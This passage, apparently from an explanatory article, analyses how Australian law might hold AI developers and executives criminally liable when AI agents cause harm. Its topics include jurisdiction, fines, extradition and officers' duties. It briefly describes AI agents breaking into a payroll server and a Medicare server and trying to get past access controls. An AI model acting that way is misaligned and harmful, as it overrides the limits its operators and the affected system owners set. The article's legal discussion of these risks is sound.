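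Suppose an AI agent breaks into a council's payroll system from a server that somebody rented with a stolen credit card. Without a suspect, police cannot show what anyone intended. The developer may have payment details, internet addresses and a copy of the instructions if the agent's model ran on its computers, but it may know nothing about the attack if the operator downloaded the weights and ran the model privately.

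A failure-to-prevent offence would let prosecutors charge the developer even if police never found the operator. It would also give developers a reason to check the identity of customers who want powerful hacking tools, and to keep records that would help police. But prosecutors would first have to prove which model the agent used. That could be hard, because different models can send the same commands to a server, and an operator can switch models halfway through an attack.

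A developer also risks being prosecuted because it is the only party anyone can find. If it took good precautions, it should be acquitted, just as it would be if the operator were also on trial. Some attacks would then go unpunished, as many ordinary hacks do now.

### California's approach to civil liability

A California law for civil cases covers more of the people involved. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to defendants that "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed somebody. They cannot avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

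Under AB 316, a person who sues still has to prove a legal claim, and a defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault. If the freight broker's competitor sued in California, the broker and the developer could each blame the other's carelessness, but neither could simply blame the agent. Tony Burke seemed to want something close to this when he made his remark about a loaded computer, although he was talking about criminal law.

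Australia could copy AB 316's list of developers, modifiers and users, but the rest of the law is harder to adapt to criminal offences. A civil court can divide the damages, for example by making the developer pay 70% and the broker 30%, while a criminal court has to decide separately whether each defendant is guilty. An Australian offence would therefore need to spell out what each party had to do, which AB 316 leaves to the ordinary law on negligence and defective products.

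### Developers in other countries

The existing hacking offences already apply to many people overseas. They have what the Criminal Code calls extended geographical jurisdiction, category A. As the Attorney-General's Department's *15.1 Extended Geographical Jurisdiction Category A* explains, there are three main ways to meet its requirements:

- Some of the conduct takes place in Australia.
- All the conduct takes place overseas, but a result of it occurs in Australia.
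- The defendant is an Australian citizen or company, wherever the conduct takes place.

If the Medicare server was in Australia, the June intrusion had a result there, even if every OpenAI employee involved was in San Francisco. Geography is therefore unlikely to be why prosecutors have not charged the company. The third rule would cover the Brisbane broker if its agent had broken into a server in Singapore.

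Under the Attorney-General's Department's *14.1 Standard geographical jurisdiction*, new federal offences get a standard form of jurisdiction unless parliament provides otherwise. The standard form lacks the third rule, so it would not cover an Australian company that did all its work on a model in Singapore and harmed only a hospital there.

#### The defence based on foreign law

Both forms of jurisdiction include a defence that could defeat prosecutions for the new offence in the most important cases. A foreign defendant is not guilty if its conduct took place wholly in another country and that country has no corresponding offence. This defence seldom helps hackers, because most countries have hacking laws. But Dynamic Business describes the failure-to-prevent offence as a world first. If that is true, an American developer that failed to take precautions in San Francisco could argue that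 no American law makes that failure a crime.

Prosecutors might answer that the agent's commands to an Australian server put part of the conduct in Australia. That argument works for hacking, where sending the commands is part of the offence, but it may not work where the company's own conduct is failing to install a filter or read a log. Parliament should therefore exclude the defence expressly if it wants the offence to apply to companies like OpenAI.

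Australia has already written one set of offences with foreign internet companies in mind. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, Australia's parliament made it a crime for online services to leave up "abhorrent violent material", such as a terrorist's own recording of a murder. According to the text on the Federal Register of Legislation, the law applies whether a company provides its service inside or outside Australia, as long as people in Australia could reasonably access the material. The maximum fine for a company is 50,000 penalty units (currently $18.2 million) or 10% of annual turnover, including sales outside Australia, whichever is greater. An AI offence could similarly apply to any developer whose model harmed somebody in Australia.

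Under the same set of offences, an online service commits a crime if it becomes aware of such material showing violence in Australia and does not refer it to the Australian Federal Police within a reasonable time. This duty to report is a useful precedent for punishing an AI company that reports an incident late.

Breaches of the other safety duties raise a further difficulty because they may have no result in Australia. If an American developer stops following its safety framework, everything happens in the United States. The new law would need to apply the duties there and define what connection with Australia is enough. Parliament can regulate foreign companies, and the Attorney-General's Department notes that the bribery offence covers them.

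#### The Attorney-General's consent

If a foreign company's conduct took place wholly overseas, prosecutors would also need the Attorney-General's written consent. The Attorney-General should consider international law, relations with the other country and whether that country is taking action itself, according to *16.1 Attorney-General’s consent* from the Attorney-General's Department. A case against an American developer might be delayed if American prosecutors were already investigating.

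Police can arrest and charge a suspect, such as an executive changing planes in Sydney, before the Attorney-General consents. But the consent requirement still lets an elected minister veto the cases most likely to upset foreign investors.

#### Serving papers, collecting fines and extraditing people

A foreign company is easier to bring to court if it carries on business in Australia, because it must then generally register and appoint a local agent who can receive legal documents. A company with only a website can dispute whether it carries on business there. The Australian Information Commissioner sued Facebook's American parent over privacy in 2020, and the two sides argued until 2023 about whether the court should have allowed serving the company overseas. The parent, by then called Meta, settled the case for $50 million in December 2024.

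Australia may find it harder to collect a fine from a foreign company than to have a court impose one. American courts generally refuse to enforce another country's criminal fines, and this can extend to civil penalties owed to a government. Australia would have to rely on the company's assets in Australia. It would have some leverage over OpenAI, which wants to keep its Australian customers, but very little over a laboratory that publishes its model weights and has no Australian business.

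Too much pressure could also lead companies to leave. Olivia Shen, a national security and AI expert, said a market as small as Australia is easier for AI companies to abandon, according to a story by the news agency AAP in The Queenslander. But if a developer stopped selling in Australia, its agents might still visit Australian websites, so the country could lose access to the products while still facing much of the risk.

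Only people can be extradited, so the failure-to-prevent option, which applies only to companies, would not let Australia extradite anyone. For other offences, Australia's treaty with the United States generally requires that the conduct be a crime punishable by more than a year in prison in both countries. Section 478.1 carries a maximum sentence of two years, but the basic American offence of taking information from a computer without permission carries a maximum of one, unless there is an aggravating factor such as financial gain. An extradition request could therefore fail even in a simple hacking case.

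### Whether executives should be liable

Toby Walsh argues that executives should face charges because fines have already failed. "We've tried fining them, and we're not the only ones," he told the Guardian, as Bot Mutiny reports.

Shen suggested that the government might use its planned digital duty of care for social media companies as a benchmark, which would carry fines of up to $109.2 million. That maximum is about 0.01% of the value of the trillion-dollar company Walsh described, equivalent to $109 for a household worth $1 million. The Queenslander notes that technology companies have already absorbed European fines of around $2 billion.

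Parliament could set much higher fines. A fine of up to 10% of turnover could cost a company with $30 billion in annual revenue $3 billion, which its directors would be unlikely to ignore. Walsh's argument is stronger as a prediction about politics, because the government has so far refused to link social media fines to global revenue. Shareholders also pay a company's fine, and an executive who approved a dangerous release may have collected a bonus and left by then, whereas an executive sentenced to prison would have to serve the sentence personally.

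Neither option in recommendation 8 mentions executives. Some would be liable anyway under the ordinary rules on complicity. If a chief executive orders staff to delete logs so the company can hide an incident from the regulator, she may well be an accomplice to the company's offence. But an accomplice must intend to help, so these rules would not cover an executive who never asked whether the agents were safe.

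Workplace safety law covers that executive because it gives officers their own duty to use due diligence to ensure that the company meets its safety obligations. This includes understanding the company's main dangers, providing enough money and staff, and checking that warnings reach somebody who acts on them. A court can convict an officer even if the company has not been convicted. In an AI company, the duty might require a director to ask how many agents tried to get past access controls last month, and to act if nobody knows.

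Another method is to make companies name the person responsible. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* already advises large organisations to make a named executive accountable for the risks of their own AI use. The Financial Accountability Regime, which has applied to Australian banks since 2024, goes further by requiring them to register the executives responsible for each important area. An executive who fails in those duties can lose part of their bonus, and a regulator can ban them from such jobs. These penalties are much milder than prison, but a regulator can impose them without proving a crime.

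The harshest method would treat every director as guilty of the company's offence unless the director could prove otherwise. In 2012, Australian governments rightly agreed on guidelines that discourage this. A director who joined the board a week before an intrusion may have had no chance to prevent it. The threat of prison could also drive careful people away from safety jobs and leave those jobs to less careful people.

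Personal liability could also make companies more secretive. An executive who might go to prison over an incident has a stronger reason to hide it than one whose company might pay a fine. Parliament could reduce this risk by reserving prison for executives who knowingly or recklessly ignored a serious danger or concealed it, and by giving credit to those who reported it promptly.

The people who decide how OpenAI trains its models mostly work in the United States, and Australia might never get them into a courtroom. Australian police could more easily arrest the company's local sales manager, who probably has no say over training. A fair offence would have to depend on an executive's actual control over the model, and that would exclude most of the people the police could easily arrest.
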